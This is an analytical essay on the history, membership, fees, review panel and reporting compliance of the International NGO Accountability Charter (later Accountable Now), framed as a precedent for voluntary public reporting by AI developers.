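# The International NGO Accountability Charter as a precedent for voluntary public reporting by AI developers

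## What was the International NGO Accountability Charter, and what did signing it require?

The International NGO Accountability Charter was a code of conduct that eleven international non-governmental organisations (INGOs), including Oxfam, Amnesty International and Greenpeace, adopted in June 2006. Joining was voluntary, but members had to publish a yearly report assessing their conduct against standards they had agreed to. Companies that train the most capable AI models have been signing promises about safety and disclosure since 2023. The Charter's twenty-year record bears on whether those companies would join a similar scheme and whether joining would change what they do.

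### Origins

By the early 2000s, INGOs had spent years accusing governments and companies of being unaccountable, and they were beginning to face the same accusation. Jeremy Hobbs, then executive director of Oxfam International, complained of hostile press coverage in which reporters kept asking "Who are these NGOs accountable to?" (quoted in Michael Jarvis, *NGOs agree to a code of conduct*), and added that the organisations could no longer avoid the question. *Strengthening the Accountability of International Non-Governmental Organizations* (2003), a paper from Harvard's Hauser Center for Nonprofit Organizations, lists donors, clients, partner organisations and the targets of advocacy campaigns among those who also wanted more accountability.

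The leaders also had reasons of their own. In 2001 or 2002 the heads of Oxfam, Amnesty, Greenpeace and the Save the Children Alliance met to discuss common problems. In Accountable Now's *Driving Accountability*, written in August 2026, the person who headed the Save the Children Alliance at the time recalled four arguments from that conversation. Governments and businesses, when challenged, now demanded accountability in return, and the people receiving aid had started to demand it too. The other two arguments were about management. A chief executive who did not know how the organisation was performing was in "permanent fog", and a federation of some thirty national bodies wasted effort when none of them knew what the others were doing. This is a founder's memory of a meeting a quarter of a century earlier, so some details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, the Charter was meant from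 the start both to help leaders manage their organisations and to defend them against critics. These purposes conflict, because reports are most useful for management when they are candid about failure, and organisations facing critics have a reason to be less candid.

The four decided to hire a consultant for a first draft. INGO leaders then took up the idea in a series of workshops, which CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, ran with the Hauser Center, using money from the Ford Foundation. According to Accountable Now's own history, participants at the first workshop in 2003 called for a common charter, and a task force presented one at the 2005 workshop. Eleven organisations adopted it on 6 June 2006: ActionAid International, Amnesty International, CIVICUS, Consumers International, Greenpeace International, Oxfam International, the International Save the Children Alliance,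 Survival International, the International Federation Terre des Hommes, Transparency International and World YWCA. In their launch statement, which Scoop published as *NGOs lead by example with accountability charter*, they called the Charter "only the first step". The system for reporting and review had yet to be set up.

CIVICUS acted as secretariat at first. In February 2008 the signatories registered a British company, International NGO Charter of Accountability Ltd, with its own board of directors, and Amnesty hosted it. Some academic papers date the launch to 2008, although the commitments date from 2006, most likely because the company that administered the Charter was set up in 2008. The first reports were also due that August.

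### What the signatories promised

The founding text, *International Non Governmental Organisations' Accountability Charter* (2005), is six pages long and dated 20 December 2005. Its promises fall under nine principles: respect for universal principles (chiefly human rights), independence, responsible advocacy, effective programmes, non-discrimination, transparency, good governance, ethical fundraising and professional management.

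Much of the Charter is weakly worded. Signatories "aim to be" independent, "seek to comply" with the reporting laws of the countries where they work, and agree to apply the Charter "progressively", with no deadline. Other promises are firm enough for an outsider to check. Each organisation must have a governing body that supervises and evaluates the chief executive, written procedures for conflicts of interest, and a general meeting that can appoint and replace the governing body. A qualified independent accountant must audit the yearly accounts.

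Reporting is one of the Charter's firm commitments. Each signatory must report at least once a year on its mission, the results of its programmes and campaigns, its environmental impact, its governance and main office-holders, its main sources of funding, its finances, and its compliance with the Charter. But the 2005 text does not assign anyone to review these reports, and it includes no complaints procedure or penalty.

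A working group of members rewrote the commitments in 2014 but kept the word "progressively". *The Accountability Charter* (2014) has ten commitments. "Participation" replaced "effective programmes", and environmental responsibility became a separate commitment that included a written environmental management system. Under each heading, the new text set out what the commitment "will require", which gave readers more to check, such as a working feedback and complaints mechanism, a published process for adopting policy positions, and a right of reply for anyone a member publicly criticises. Members also agreed to submit every report to an Independent Review Panel, which had by then been working for four years, and to publish the report with the panel's feedback on their own websites and the Charter's.

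### One reporting cycle

The earliest reports had no outside reader. While a permanent template was being prepared, signatories filled in a form called the Interim Reporting Framework. They ticked "fully", "partially", "not at all" or "not applicable" beside each good practice on a list, and their chair and chief executive signed the form. Members were told not to send evidence, but to keep it ready in case the Charter's board, a donor or a journalist asked for it.

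Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples' rights, returned a form for 2007 that shows the weakness of this method. It ticked "partially" when asked whether it had written policies governing its advocacy, and added "Policies to be written". On the next line, it ticked "fully" when asked whether its practice complied with those policies.

From 2010, Charter members had a standard template for their reports and a panel to read them. The template came from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose guidelines many of the world's largest companies use for their sustainability reports. GRI issued a version for NGOs, the NGO Sector Supplement, in May 2010. Charter members had played a prominent part in bringing it about, as Traxler, Greiling and Hebesberger (2018) note in *GRI Sustainability Reporting by INGOs*, and the Charter obliged them to use it. According to The Accountant,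 the supplement added topics including programme effectiveness, public advocacy, ethical fundraising and the engagement of affected people.

By 2014 the Charter's version of the template had 36 profile disclosures and 20 performance indicators. The profile disclosures described the organisation, starting with a statement on strategy from its chief executive (1.1). The performance indicators covered the effectiveness of its programmes, its fundraising and communication, and its handling of money, staff, the environment and its effects on wider society. One indicator, NGO2, covered the handling of complaints. Members had to explain any item they left out.

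Members sent their finished reports first to the secretariat, by then in Berlin, which compared them with the template. In its *Note on accountability report* (2011), the secretariat wrote that Panos, a member network of media-development institutes, had given information on only ten indicators. The secretariat had asked Panos whether that was correct, and Panos confirmed it. The report then went to the panel with the secretariat's list of shortfalls.

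Wambui Kimathi, Richard Manning and Gavin Neath signed the panel's letters in March 2011. Kimathi had served on Kenya's national human rights commission, Manning had chaired the committee through which wealthy countries coordinate their aid, and Neath was a senior executive for sustainability at the consumer-goods company Unilever. The INGO Accountability Charter's *Feedback to Panos* (2011) explains how they reviewed that round's 17 reports. They assessed how complete each report was, how strong the evidence behind its self-assessment was, and whether the organisation showed any commitment to using the process, "as opposed to a box-ticking exercise". They looked for evidence in policy documents and in examples of the policies in action, including unsuccessful examples.

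The panel wrote that meeting every element of the template was not essential at that stage, and that some of it might be too demanding for small organisations. It was blunter about how little Panos's national chapters had contributed, and suggested that if this could not change, Panos might consider whether reporting was a rewarding exercise for it at all. Later letters came with item-by-item assessments. In the *Cover Note on Accountability Report* for Amnesty International, for example, Hunt, Kimathi and colleagues (2013) marked the chief executive's statement "Fully addressed".

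The member then had about four weeks to reply and point out factual errors. After that, the panel's letter, any reply and the report were to appear together on the Charter's website. Publishing the assessment with the report matters because a reader who would never work through dozens of indicators can still read a three-page letter listing what is missing.

The following year, the panel checked whether the member had followed its advice. By 2013 it was doing this with a Gap Analysis table, which listed the commitments it had found in a member's report for the member to update and return with its next one. That June, in the INGO Accountability Charter's *Letter to Panos* (2013), the panel said it would have liked to see progress on the concerns it had raised before. It acknowledged that Panos had been through a hard year and had closed one of its institutes, and it recommended working on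 monitoring and evaluation first and leaving the environmental items for later.

The same step went more smoothly with Amnesty. In its *Improvement Analysis for Amnesty 2014*, the panel praised the organisation for reporting its own weaknesses. For example, Amnesty had reported that only 17% of its national entities said they fully involved stakeholders at all stages. The analysis also included a blank space headed "Actions taken" for Amnesty to fill in. According to the panel's *Feedback from the Independent Review Panel*, Amnesty's next submission was a short interim report built around that analysis.

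In 2015 the Charter let a number of members submit a full report every second year and a brief one on three to five urgent issues in the years between. It also added a third review round each year so that the panel could read reports sooner after they arrived. The INGO Accountability Charter's *Overview 2015 & Outlook 2016* reports that panel members also began to look briefly at each organisation's website and some of its social media. Otherwise they relied on what members had written about themselves.

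### Complaints and expulsion

The Charter had a two-level complaints procedure, which let in information from people who might see things differently from the member writing the report. Each member had to run its own complaints mechanism, open to staff and outsiders, with a clear process and a time limit. In its 2013 letters, the panel reminded members that this was now mandatory. A complainant who thought the member had handled the matter badly could then turn to the panel. The law firm Freshfields helped the Charter draft the procedure and the panel's terms of reference in 2012, free of charge.

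Accountable Now's *Articles of Association* (2023) contain a late version of the rules. The panel monitors reports, reviews members' conduct after complaints and recommends sanctions, but it cannot impose them. The trustees can expel a member by a 75% majority, after giving "due consideration" to the panel's view. They may do so if a member breaches the commitments, fails to report on time, persistently ignores reporting failures that the panel has pointed out, falls six months behind with its fees, or takes no adequate steps after a complaint that the panel has reviewed. The trustees can also expel a member whose continued presence would harm the organisation if they agree unanimously. If they do not, a majority of the members can expel it.

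At least 60% of the trustees must be representatives of member organisations. The trustees also appoint the panel, again by a 75% majority, for three-year terms that can be renewed once. So most of the people who choose the panel and decide whether to act on its judgments come from the organisations it reviews. But panel members must be independent of every member organisation or declare any conflict of interest, and the trustees must publish the candidates' names thirty days before voting and may not interfere in the panel's deliberations.

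New members faced a stricter test than established ones. According to the INGO Accountability Charter's *Annual report 2012* (2013), the board first admitted an organisation as an affiliate, and it became a full member once the panel had vetted and approved its first report.

*Making use of the Charter brand*, a set of slides for members, included the message that the Charter "has teeth" and that members in serious breach "are removed". The 2023 articles, however, permit expulsion without requiring it.

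### Legrain's objections

Most of these mechanisms were missing in 2006, when Philippe Legrain, a writer on globalisation, read the new Charter. In *A flawed charter*, he called it "a positive first step" but objected that it was voluntary and that nobody checked whether signatories kept to it. He pointed out that INGOs distrusted the voluntary codes of business, and said their own code deserved the same suspicion. He also asked how fast "progressively" meant, and wanted independent monitoring.

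The 2010 panel at least partly met the demand for monitoring. People from outside the member organisations now read the reports and described what was lacking in letters intended for publication. But Legrain had asked who would check that the Charter was being enforced, and the panel mainly checked reports. An organisation that described its policies well but followed them badly could still earn a good letter. In 2013 the panel itself told members that many reports gave a good overview of policies but were less strong in showing systematic practice, and often relatively weak on evidence of assurance. Nobody ever set a deadline for what members were to do "progressively".

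Legrain also objected to the list of stakeholders, whose ten entries included future generations and ecosystems. He argued that an organisation accountable to everyone is in effect accountable to no one, and that an ecosystem cannot hold anybody to account. A review panel could do little about this because it had not written the list. The 2014 revision dropped the media and put the people whose rights a member seeks to protect first, but it kept future generations and ecosystems. Legrain seems right about enforcement. Members can use the list to see whose interests to consider, but it gives those stakeholders no way to object, and the complaints procedure helps only those who can use it.

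Legrain's remaining complaint was about money and influence. Under the 2005 text, donors could stay anonymous unless a gift was large enough to be "relevant to our independence", a test he found worryingly vague, and directors did not have to reveal their other business and political ties. The interim form of 2008 was more precise on one point, treating an organisation as independent only if less than half its income came from a single source. The panel introduced in 2010 did not resolve the questions about donors or directors. The 2014 text required members to disclose any donor whose gift "could be seen to compromise" independence. This was a lower threshold for disclosure, but it still set no amount, so members made the first judgment about their own donors. Members also had to have rules for board members to declare conflicts of interest, but those declarations did not have to be public.

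### The new name and the Global Standard

The Charter became Accountable Now in June 2016. The Charity Commission, which registers charities in England and Wales, lists both names as working names of the same organization. The organization's legal company kept its original name.

The commitments changed soon afterwards. In 2015 the Swedish government's aid agency had agreed to fund a common standard, and the Charter drew it up with seven other accountability networks, including InterAction in the United States, Viwango in Kenya and the Voluntary Action Network India. The partners found that their codes overlapped heavily. The new standard was to start from promises to the people an organisation serves, its supporters, donors and staff, and the public, whereas most of the existing codes started from administrative matters such as governance and management.

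The Global Standard for CSO (civil society organisation) Accountability appeared in 2017 with twelve commitments, and Accountable Now rebuilt its reporting around them. It said the purpose was to shift attention from donors and governments to the people affected by the work. The panel's letters reflected this shift. In Accountable Now's *Amnesty International Independent Review Panel Feedback* (2021), the panel told Amnesty that its key focus was "accountability to those you serve". The yearly report was still compulsory then, though Accountable Now later made its traditional reporting framework optional.

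## How many NGOs signed, and why not more?

Eleven organisations adopted the Charter in June 2006, and ten years later it had 25 members. Most of the figures below come from the Charter's own documents, and only some of them include affiliates as well as full members.

| Date | Members | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | 11 | Founding signatories |
| End of 2012 | At least 24 | Full members and affiliates |
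| Late 2014 | 18 | Full members only |
| About 2015 | 19 | Full members only |
| December 2015 | 24 | Full members and affiliates |
| End of 2016 | 25 | Full members and affiliates |
| Undated, after June 2016 | 27 | All members |
| 2006 to 2026 | Over 60 | Every organisation that has ever been a member |

The figure for 2012 is a minimum. The INGO Accountability Charter's annual report for that year linked to the websites of 23 members. Oxfam was not among them, but its executive director was chairing the Charter's board at the time, so there must have been at least 24 members.

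Membership then seems to have dipped. Four of the 24 members listed in the INGO Accountability Charter's *Annual Report 2015* had joined that year, which suggests there were about 20 members at the end of 2014. In 2016 the aid agency ADRA and MIO-ECSDE, a federation of Mediterranean environmental groups, joined, while HelpAge International left after little more than a year, according to Accountable Now's *Annual Report 2016*. The figure of 27 comes from the *Accountable Now* page of the International Civil Society Centre, which hosted the secretariat.

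For its twentieth anniversary, Accountable Now (2026) announced that it had supported over 60 member organisations since its founding. Neither that article nor its companion piece, *Launching 20 Reflections From 20 Years*, gives the current number of members. If it is still close to 27, more than half of the organisations that ever joined have left.

### Was uptake low?

At first, only organisations with affiliates, a presence or programmes in at least five countries could join. In 2012 the members opened the Charter to any organisation that worked mainly internationally or on international issues. But a national organisation could join only if its own country had no equivalent code. Accountable Now's *Trustee Meeting Minutes January 2017* (2017) show that the trustees applied this condition to SolidarityNow, a Greek group working with migrants.

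There is no register of the organisations that met these tests. The standard directory, published by the Union of International Associations, lists tens of thousands of international NGOs, but many are professional societies and trade federations with little reason to consider such a code. Even if only a thousand were realistic candidates, twenty-five members would be 2.5% of them.

Another code for NGOs has attracted far more members. The CHS Alliance (2025), whose members work to the Core Humanitarian Standard for aid organisations, had 280 members in October 2025, up from 242 a year earlier. National and local groups, most of which the Charter did not admit, made up 54% of them. Without those groups, the Alliance would still have had about 130 members, roughly five times as many as the Charter had in 2016.

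The Charter looks more successful when judged by the size of its members. In the INGO Accountability Charter's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2014* (2014), the Charter's chair, Jeremy Hobbs, described it as "signed by most of the largest NGOs in the world". This was generous, since Save the Children had left and Médecins Sans Frontières appears on neither the 2012 list nor the later list of nineteen full members. But the members did include Oxfam, World Vision, CARE, Plan, SOS Children's Villages and the Bangladeshi development organisation BRAC, as well as Amnesty and Greenpeace, two of the world's best-known campaigning groups.

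However, some well-known signatories had committed much less than their whole organisation. Many large INGOs are federations of national bodies, which hold most of the staff and money, coordinated by a small international secretariat. CARE International's *CARE INGO Charter Report FY2013* covered only the secretariat, which CARE described as "a small fraction of our confederation's capacity and resources". In 2017 the trustees admitted the international secretariat of ChildFund Alliance as an affiliate, and its chief executive hoped that the national branches would follow within a few years.

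At the same meeting, the trustees discussed the large networks that had signed up only their secretariats. According to Accountable Now's *Trustees Meeting Minutes April 2017* (2017), someone suggested putting them in a separate category with a higher fee, to cover the basic costs of membership. This implies that some of them were paying less than their membership cost Accountable Now. They also benefited because a donor who saw a famous name on the membership list could easily assume that the whole federation reported.

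### Departures and the 2013 fee rise

In about 2015, the Charter had nineteen full members, including eight of its eleven founders. The three missing founders were Save the Children, Survival International and Consumers International.

Save the Children and Survival probably left before the Charter raised its fees in January 2013, since neither is on the 2012 list, although Oxfam's absence shows that the list is incomplete. Survival's director, Stephen Corry, had called the Charter "a vital step" in the launch statement that Scoop published.

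Consumers International left later. In a June 2009 blog post, it called the Charter "incredibly important" for keeping the public's trust and noted that new members were looking to join (Consumers International, 2009). It was still reporting three years later, when the panel reviewed its report for 2010 (Hunt, Kimathi and colleagues, 2012, *April 2012 Round Feedback letter from Panel to Consumers International*). It was on the membership list at the end of 2012 but not among the nineteen members listed later. Of the three missing founders, it is the only one known to have been a member just before the fee rise.

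Nine other organisations on the 2012 list had apparently left by December 2015: Consumers International, the Catholic aid organisations Caritas and Cordaid, the environmental groups Bankwatch and The Forest Trust, EarthRights International, the International Council for Adult Education, the Uruguayan institute ITeM, and Panos. They were not among the 24 members at that date, which were the nineteen full members, the four newcomers of 2015 and IRC, a Dutch water and sanitation organisation.

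The timing suggests that the fee rise may have driven some members out. The members had agreed to a substantial increase because the Charter had ambitious plans and very little money. They also agreed to freeze the new fees for three years. The rise produced a surplus of €60,375 for 2013, even as members left.

But the minutes and annual reports give no reasons for these departures, and the fee was not the only change. Members now also had to run a complaints mechanism. Hobbs told the 2014 meeting that the Charter excluded members that did not perform, so some of the nine may not have left by choice. Panos was also in difficulty, having just closed one of its institutes. BRAC and Islamic Relief joined at the higher fees in 2013, as did Terre des Hommes, a founder that the minutes list as a new member. The higher fees may have put off small organisations, but they did not put off all the large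 ones.

The Charter's dependence on fees also gave it a reason to be lenient with its members, since expelling a large one would have cost it up to €25,000 a year. Grants for particular projects later brought in more money, but it still depended on fees. Accountable Now's *October Meeting Minutes* (2021) record that in October 2020 the trustees wanted to check whether members could still afford to pay. In the *2023 Annual Report*, Accountable Now's executive director, Megan Colnar, disclosed the organisation's first major deficit and wrote that it could no longer rely solely on fees.

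### Two theories of why organisations join

Researchers have two main explanations for why NGOs sign voluntary codes. The first, club theory, comes from economics. Donors, whom economists call principals, usually cannot see how well an organisation spends their money. A careful charity and a careless one may look much alike to them, and both will claim to be careful. The careful charity can signal the difference by joining a code with strict rules and outside checks, provided that the careless one would find the rules too burdensome or would risk expulsion.

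On this account, a code is an accountability club, whose members accept the burden of its rules to gain a reputation that outsiders cannot share. A better reputation may help them raise more money, and governments may decide that a credible code makes regulation unnecessary. Club theory therefore predicts that members will care a great deal about whether donors have heard of the code and will complain about the burden of membership.

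The second explanation, constructivism, is that organisations act on shared beliefs about how a responsible organisation should behave. As NGO leaders discuss accountability, they come to see public reporting as part of doing their job properly. On this view, they join a code because they think it is right and because they want to learn from their peers. The code can therefore succeed even if no donor has heard of it, as long as it changes what its members expect of themselves.

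The two explanations are compatible, and the founders gave both kinds of reason in 2006. In their launch statement, they cited "an internal desire to be transparent and accountable" and closer scrutiny of the sector, including from "those who seek to curtail NGO activities". The best test is a code that few outsiders know about, because members who join only to impress donors should soon stop paying for it.

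### What members said about joining

The Charter came close to being such a code. In 2015 its managers reported that when they asked for advice on a new strategy, they often heard, "You do great work – but few people know about it."

Between August and November 2014, an academic researcher interviewed 26 people for the first independent study of how the Charter's members and managers judged it. Sixteen worked for 11 of the 18 full members and had either helped decide to join or worked closely on the reports. The other ten had helped run the Charter as board members, panel members or staff. The researcher asked why NGOs joined, what they gained and lost by joining, and how much more accountable membership made them, then compared the answers with the Charter's documents.

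All 26 agreed that the main attraction was legitimacy. Thirteen of the sixteen NGO staff said that their organisation had joined partly to ward off criticism from donors, the media and political opponents. This is fairly strong evidence, because it is unflattering to admit. An interviewee from Amnesty said that when governments questioned its legitimacy, it had sometimes been able to point to its membership of the Charter.

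There was much less evidence that membership brought in money. No major donor required it, and none of the interviewees said it had helped their organisation keep or increase its funding. One asked, "Are we all just writing reports that no one else reads?" Interviewees generally accepted that outsiders rarely opened the reports on the Charter's website.

Yet these organisations kept paying. Thirteen of the sixteen named learning from other members as one of the most valuable parts of membership, and some also said the panel's feedback had improved their practices. The researcher took this as support for constructivism, since members evidently valued something besides the signal.

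That reading is reasonable, but club theory can explain more of the pattern than it first seems to. A signal can attract donors only if they already recognise it, but an organisation under attack can explain the Charter to a minister or a journalist and hand over its report. Membership then works like insurance, and is most useful to organisations famous or confrontational enough to attract attacks. This would help explain why a little-known code had so many famous members and so few obscure ones.

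### Costs and poor fit

The annual fee at the time ranged from €1,000 for organisations with an income below €1 million to €25,000 for those with more than €1 billion. Small organisations paid less, but the fee was a larger share of their income. A €1,000 fee is 0.1% of a €1 million income, 40 times the 0.0025% that a €25,000 fee represents for an organisation with €1 billion.

Seven of the sixteen NGO staff complained about the resources membership required, including staff time spent on reports. Six of the seven worked for humanitarian or development organisations, which already had to meet donors' reporting rules and often followed other codes. They worried about collecting the same information several times for different readers. In federations, staff also had to get information from national offices where few people had heard of the Charter.

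Some campaigning groups found the Charter's discussions less useful than other members did. Janet Dalziell of Greenpeace, who was on the Charter's board, said that discussions of accountability there centred on the worries of organisations funded by governments and other very large donors. Greenpeace had no such donors, and she found much of the discussion irrelevant and potentially distracting. Clare Doube of Amnesty, another board member, felt that Amnesty sometimes learned less from the exchanges than others did. Campaigns for future generations or animals also cannot ask those they aim to help for their views, whereas an aid agency can usually identify the people who use a well it has dug. One interviewee from a campaigning group suspected that some organisations stayed away because they feared a poor assessment under a framework designed for development work.

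That last remark was a guess about other organisations. All the NGO staff interviewed worked for organisations that had joined and stayed, so the interviews are better evidence of what members valued than of why there were so few.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the decision might look to an organisation that has not yet joined. Take an INGO with an income just above €1 billion. Its fee of €25,000 is real, but every other number here is an assumption chosen for illustration. Suppose that the staff time needed for the report costs €35,000 a year, which brings the total cost to €60,000. Suppose also that the INGO has 200 institutional donors, and that each one that recognises Charter membership is worth an extra €3,000 a year to it, through larger grants or fewer checks. If *p* is the share of donors that recognise membership, the yearly gain from joining is:

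200 × *p* × €3,000 − €60,000

The INGO breaks even if 10% of its donors recognise the Charter, and gains €120,000 a year if 30% do. At 2%, which is closer to what the interviewees described, joining brings in €12,000 a year, €48,000 less than it costs.

The value of membership as insurance could change the result. If the INGO has a 5% chance each year of a public row about its accountability, and membership would reduce the damage by €1 million, that protection is worth €50,000 a year on average. Joining now would then leave the INGO better off, though only by €2,000, plus the value of anything its staff learn from other members.

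Signing is less likely to pay off for a small organisation. Suppose it has an income of €800,000 and ten donors, each worth the same €3,000 if it recognises the Charter. The fee is €1,000, and a simpler report takes €10,000 of staff time. About 37% of its donors would have to recognise the Charter for the signal to cover this €11,000 cost. A small organisation is also less likely to need the Charter as insurance against attacks, since newspapers and governments seldom attack little-known organisations.

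Recognition also depends on how many organisations have already joined. Each new member makes the code slightly better known, but most of that benefit goes to the other members, so a code can stay small even if everyone would gain from a large one. A big donor could solve this problem by requiring membership, because its grantees would then have a reason to join even if other donors had never heard of the code. Rival codes made recognition harder still. In 2014 Hobbs counted more than 300 accountability frameworks for NGOs, and few donors could have known which were strict.

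The Charter's leaders tried to make membership less work and more attractive. They cut the paperwork for established members, and in 2016 they changed the organization's name, which they called a "tongue twister", to Accountable Now. Even so, by 2020 they were asking a consultant what Accountable Now offered that the Core Humanitarian Standard did not. In February 2021 the review panel discussed whether reporting was the main value of membership, according to Accountable Now's *Board of Trustees Virtual Meeting* (2021).

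Organisations no longer have to join to use the reporting service. Accountable Now's *Membership Fees* lists a "Dynamic Accountability Core Report" that full members get with their membership and non-members can buy for $3,000 to $15,000. This may bring in organisations that would never have joined, but the report is no longer a benefit reserved for members.

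## Did members report what they had promised to report?

During the Charter's first decade, most members seem to have submitted their reports, which covered most of what the Charter required. But many answers were thin, and the Charter required no more than about half of the main items in the GRI template it had helped create. In the 2020s it stopped requiring that kind of report.

### The tick-box reports

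The first reports, due in August 2008, were the tick-box forms of the INGO Accountability Charter's *Interim Reporting Framework*. Survival International's form for 2007, an early example, is most informative about money. Survival's income rose from about 1.01 million in 2005 to 1.25 million in 2007 (presumably in pounds, though the form gives no currency). None of it came from governments or businesses. But Survival left blank the rows for total expenditure and for income and spending by country, although it had offices in six European countries.

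The rest of the form lists 35 good practices. Survival ticked "fully" or "yes" for 32, "partially" for two and "not applicable" for one. It claimed to follow a non-discrimination policy it had yet to write, just as it had claimed to follow an unwritten advocacy policy.

Survival ticked one box on the form to confirm that it published an annual report covering its results, environmental impact, governance, funding and finances. These topics made up most of what the Charter required members to report each year. Survival did not have to repeat the information on the form, so a reader of the form could learn that it had reported on its environmental impact but not what the impact was.

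The International Council for Adult Education, a network with a staff of eight in Montevideo, was more open about its gaps on the same INGO Accountability Charter form. It had no written policy on advocacy or on which donations to refuse, and explained that its history and ethical beliefs guided its choice of funders. Its income exceeded its spending by about $81,000 in 2007, yet it reported reserves of exactly $25,089 in each of three years. There may be a good explanation, such as grants paid in advance, but nobody was responsible for asking for one.

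### The first reviewed reports

From 2011 the secretariat counted how many items each member had covered. It recommended 28 profile disclosures and 18 performance indicators, and according to its note on Greenpeace International, Greenpeace covered exactly those 46 items. The panel called the report's completeness "good" in the INGO Accountability Charter's *Feedback to Greenpeace International* (2011).

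However, the secretariat had criticised the answers on 16 of the 18 indicators. Greenpeace had not disclosed how much its five largest donors gave. It did not collect figures on how many hours of training staff received or how many employees had regular appraisals, and it could not say how far recent changes had reduced its emissions. The secretariat could therefore count a report as complete even if it left out much of what a reader would want to know.

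Greenpeace's offices in the Netherlands and Australia-Pacific had also sent reports. The panel thought the Dutch report was good but the Australia-Pacific report was relatively weak in completeness and evidence. It suggested a single joint report in future.

These multiple reports make the total for 2012 harder to interpret. According to the INGO Accountability Charter, the panel assessed 24 reports that year. The Charter had at least 24 members at the end of the year, so each may have sent one report. But if any federation was still sending several, some members probably sent none. The Charter also said the panel had found the quality of reports to be "continuously improving", but it published no scores that would let an outsider check.

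### Scoring 18 reports against the GRI template

The most systematic evidence comes from Traxler and colleagues. In March 2015 they collected the latest report from each of the 18 members that had one on the Charter's website. They checked each report for 112 items from the GRI NGO Sector Supplement: 42 profile disclosures, seven descriptions of how the organisation managed a broad topic such as labour or the environment, and the 63 performance indicators that GRI considered "core", or relevant to most organisations.

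A report scored 1 for an item if it gave the information or explained why the item did not apply, and 0 otherwise. Two people scored the reports and discussed any disagreements. The researchers then divided the items into nine categories and calculated the percentage of items in each category that each member had covered. For example, a member that reported on seven of the 11 labour indicators scored 63.6% for labour. A member's total compliance rate was the average of its nine percentages.

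The table shows the results. Its last column, calculated separately, gives the score a member would have received for covering only the Charter's 2011 list.

| Category | Items | Average of the 18 members | Charter's 2011 list alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 42 | Just under 75% | 67% |
| Management approach | 7 | About 5.6% | 0% |
| Programme effectiveness | 6 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Economic | 9 | 37.4% | 22% |
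| Environment | 17 | 15% | 12% |
| Labour | 11 | 37.9% | 36% |
| Human rights | 8 | 4.2% | 0% |
| Society | 8 | 34.7% | 25% |
| Product responsibility | 4 | 29.2% | 25% |
| Total | 112 | 37.5% | About 32% |

Some of these figures are inferences. The item counts for the economic, human rights, society and product categories are those that best fit the study's percentages. The average for management approach assumes that the only member that reported on it covered all seven items, since one eighteenth is 5.6%.

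The total follows from the nine averages:

(75 + 5.6 + 99.1 + 37.4 + 15 + 37.9 + 4.2 + 34.7 + 29.2) ÷ 9 = 37.6

This is slightly above the published 37.5% because the profile average was a little under 75%.

Giving the categories equal weight lowers the total, because the 42 profile disclosures, which members mostly covered, together count only as much as the four product indicators. If every item counted equally, the members' average would be about 47%.

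Sixteen of the 18 members had total rates between 31% and 36%, and another was not far outside that range. The average falls from 37.5% to 34.2% without the remaining member, which the study does not name, so that member must have scored about 94%.

Some of the gaps are surprising given what these organisations do. Only one member reported on any of the human rights indicators, which cover an organisation's own conduct, including incidents of discrimination and its response to them. Amnesty and the free-expression group Article 19 were both in the sample, so at least one of them reported on none of these indicators. Many members covered only one or two of the 17 environmental indicators. Traxler and colleagues concluded that INGOs put pressure on others over the environment but were "unwilling to account for their own environmental impacts".

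### Were the reports a facade?

Traxler and colleagues suggested that critics could see this as "facade building", a term from accounting research for reporting that makes an organisation look responsible without giving outsiders much information. Charter members had helped to create a reporting standard for NGOs, which made them look like pioneers, and then followed it only selectively. The researchers also called the reports a step in the right direction and acknowledged that explaining the pattern would require interviews with members.

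The study mentions a simpler explanation but does not pursue it. Members may have done only what the Charter required, which was to apply the GRI guidelines at level C, the least thorough of levels A, B and C.

The Charter's 2011 list of 18 indicators can be used to test this. Seventeen of them can be identified from the secretariat's criticisms of Greenpeace and the panel's praise. Six are about programme effectiveness, two about the environment and one about product responsibility. None is about human rights. A member that covered these 17 indicators and the 28 profile disclosures would have scored about 32%, which is within the range where 16 of the 18 members scored.

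This estimate is rough because it assumes that all 17 indicators were among those GRI considered core, and it uses a list four years older than the study. By 2014 the Charter was asking for 36 profile disclosures and 20 indicators, which would have raised the score by at least two points. Members covered an average of about 31 profile disclosures, so either some fell short of the longer list or their reports predated it.

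Even so, the pattern within the categories also suggests that members shared an idea of the minimum they had to report. Seventeen members reported on exactly a quarter of the product indicators, and 17 on exactly a third of the economic ones. If each organisation had been hiding whatever embarrassed it most, the gaps should have varied much more. Members could also have easily made their reports look fuller by briefly explaining why an indicator did not apply, as GRI allowed, but they did not.

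This mostly clears individual members of breaking their promise. If there was a facade, it was the Charter's, because it advertised a higher standard than it enforced. *The Regulation of International NGOs* (Crack 2017) quotes GRI's claim that the supplement would let NGOs show that they met "the same standards of transparency" demanded of other sectors. The Charter had commissioned that supplement, but then required its members to apply it only at the lowest level. A donor who heard that Oxfam or Amnesty reported under GRI guidelines would probably have expected more.

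The two explanations call for different remedies. If members were evading a standard they had accepted, the Charter needed to penalise them. If they were doing what the Charter required, a longer list of requirements would probably have produced fuller reports, although it might also have driven away members who already complained about the work. The second explanation fits the evidence better. It also means the Charter could expect very little disclosure beyond its minimum, since only one member in 18 went much further.

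A compliance rate of 37.5% is therefore a poor measure of whether members kept their promises, because they had never promised to cover all 112 items. (Researchers who score AI companies on their commitments also have to decide what to measure them against.) But the rate overstates the quality of the reports, because a report got full marks for an item even if its answer was as incomplete as many of those the secretariat had criticised in Greenpeace's report.

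### Few people read the reports

The people Crack interviewed in 2014 generally accepted that outsiders rarely read the reports, and some said that few people read them even within their own organisations. One NGO employee asked whether a report that "only four people" had read could count as accountability. Members might have had a reason to go beyond the minimum if donors or journalists had been reading the reports.

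These were impressions, and "four people" may have been a figure of speech. Crack's article gives no download figures. But the interviewees had little reason to understate the audience for their own work, and people who helped run the Charter had doubts too. One of them thought the general public would never read the reports, and hoped that officials at DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, might, but had "no idea" whether they did.

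That interviewee still thought the reports worthwhile, because organisations had to examine themselves to write them. This is a reasonable defence of reporting as a management exercise, but a weaker defence of reporting as a way to hold organisations to account, which requires somebody outside to notice when an answer is missing.

For most reports, only the secretariat and the panel could be relied on to notice gaps. Traxler and colleagues pointed out that large companies face investors who care about sustainability and agencies that rate them on it, whereas INGOs had no equally powerful readers. The media had not covered the gaps in INGOs' reports either.

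### From a duty to an option

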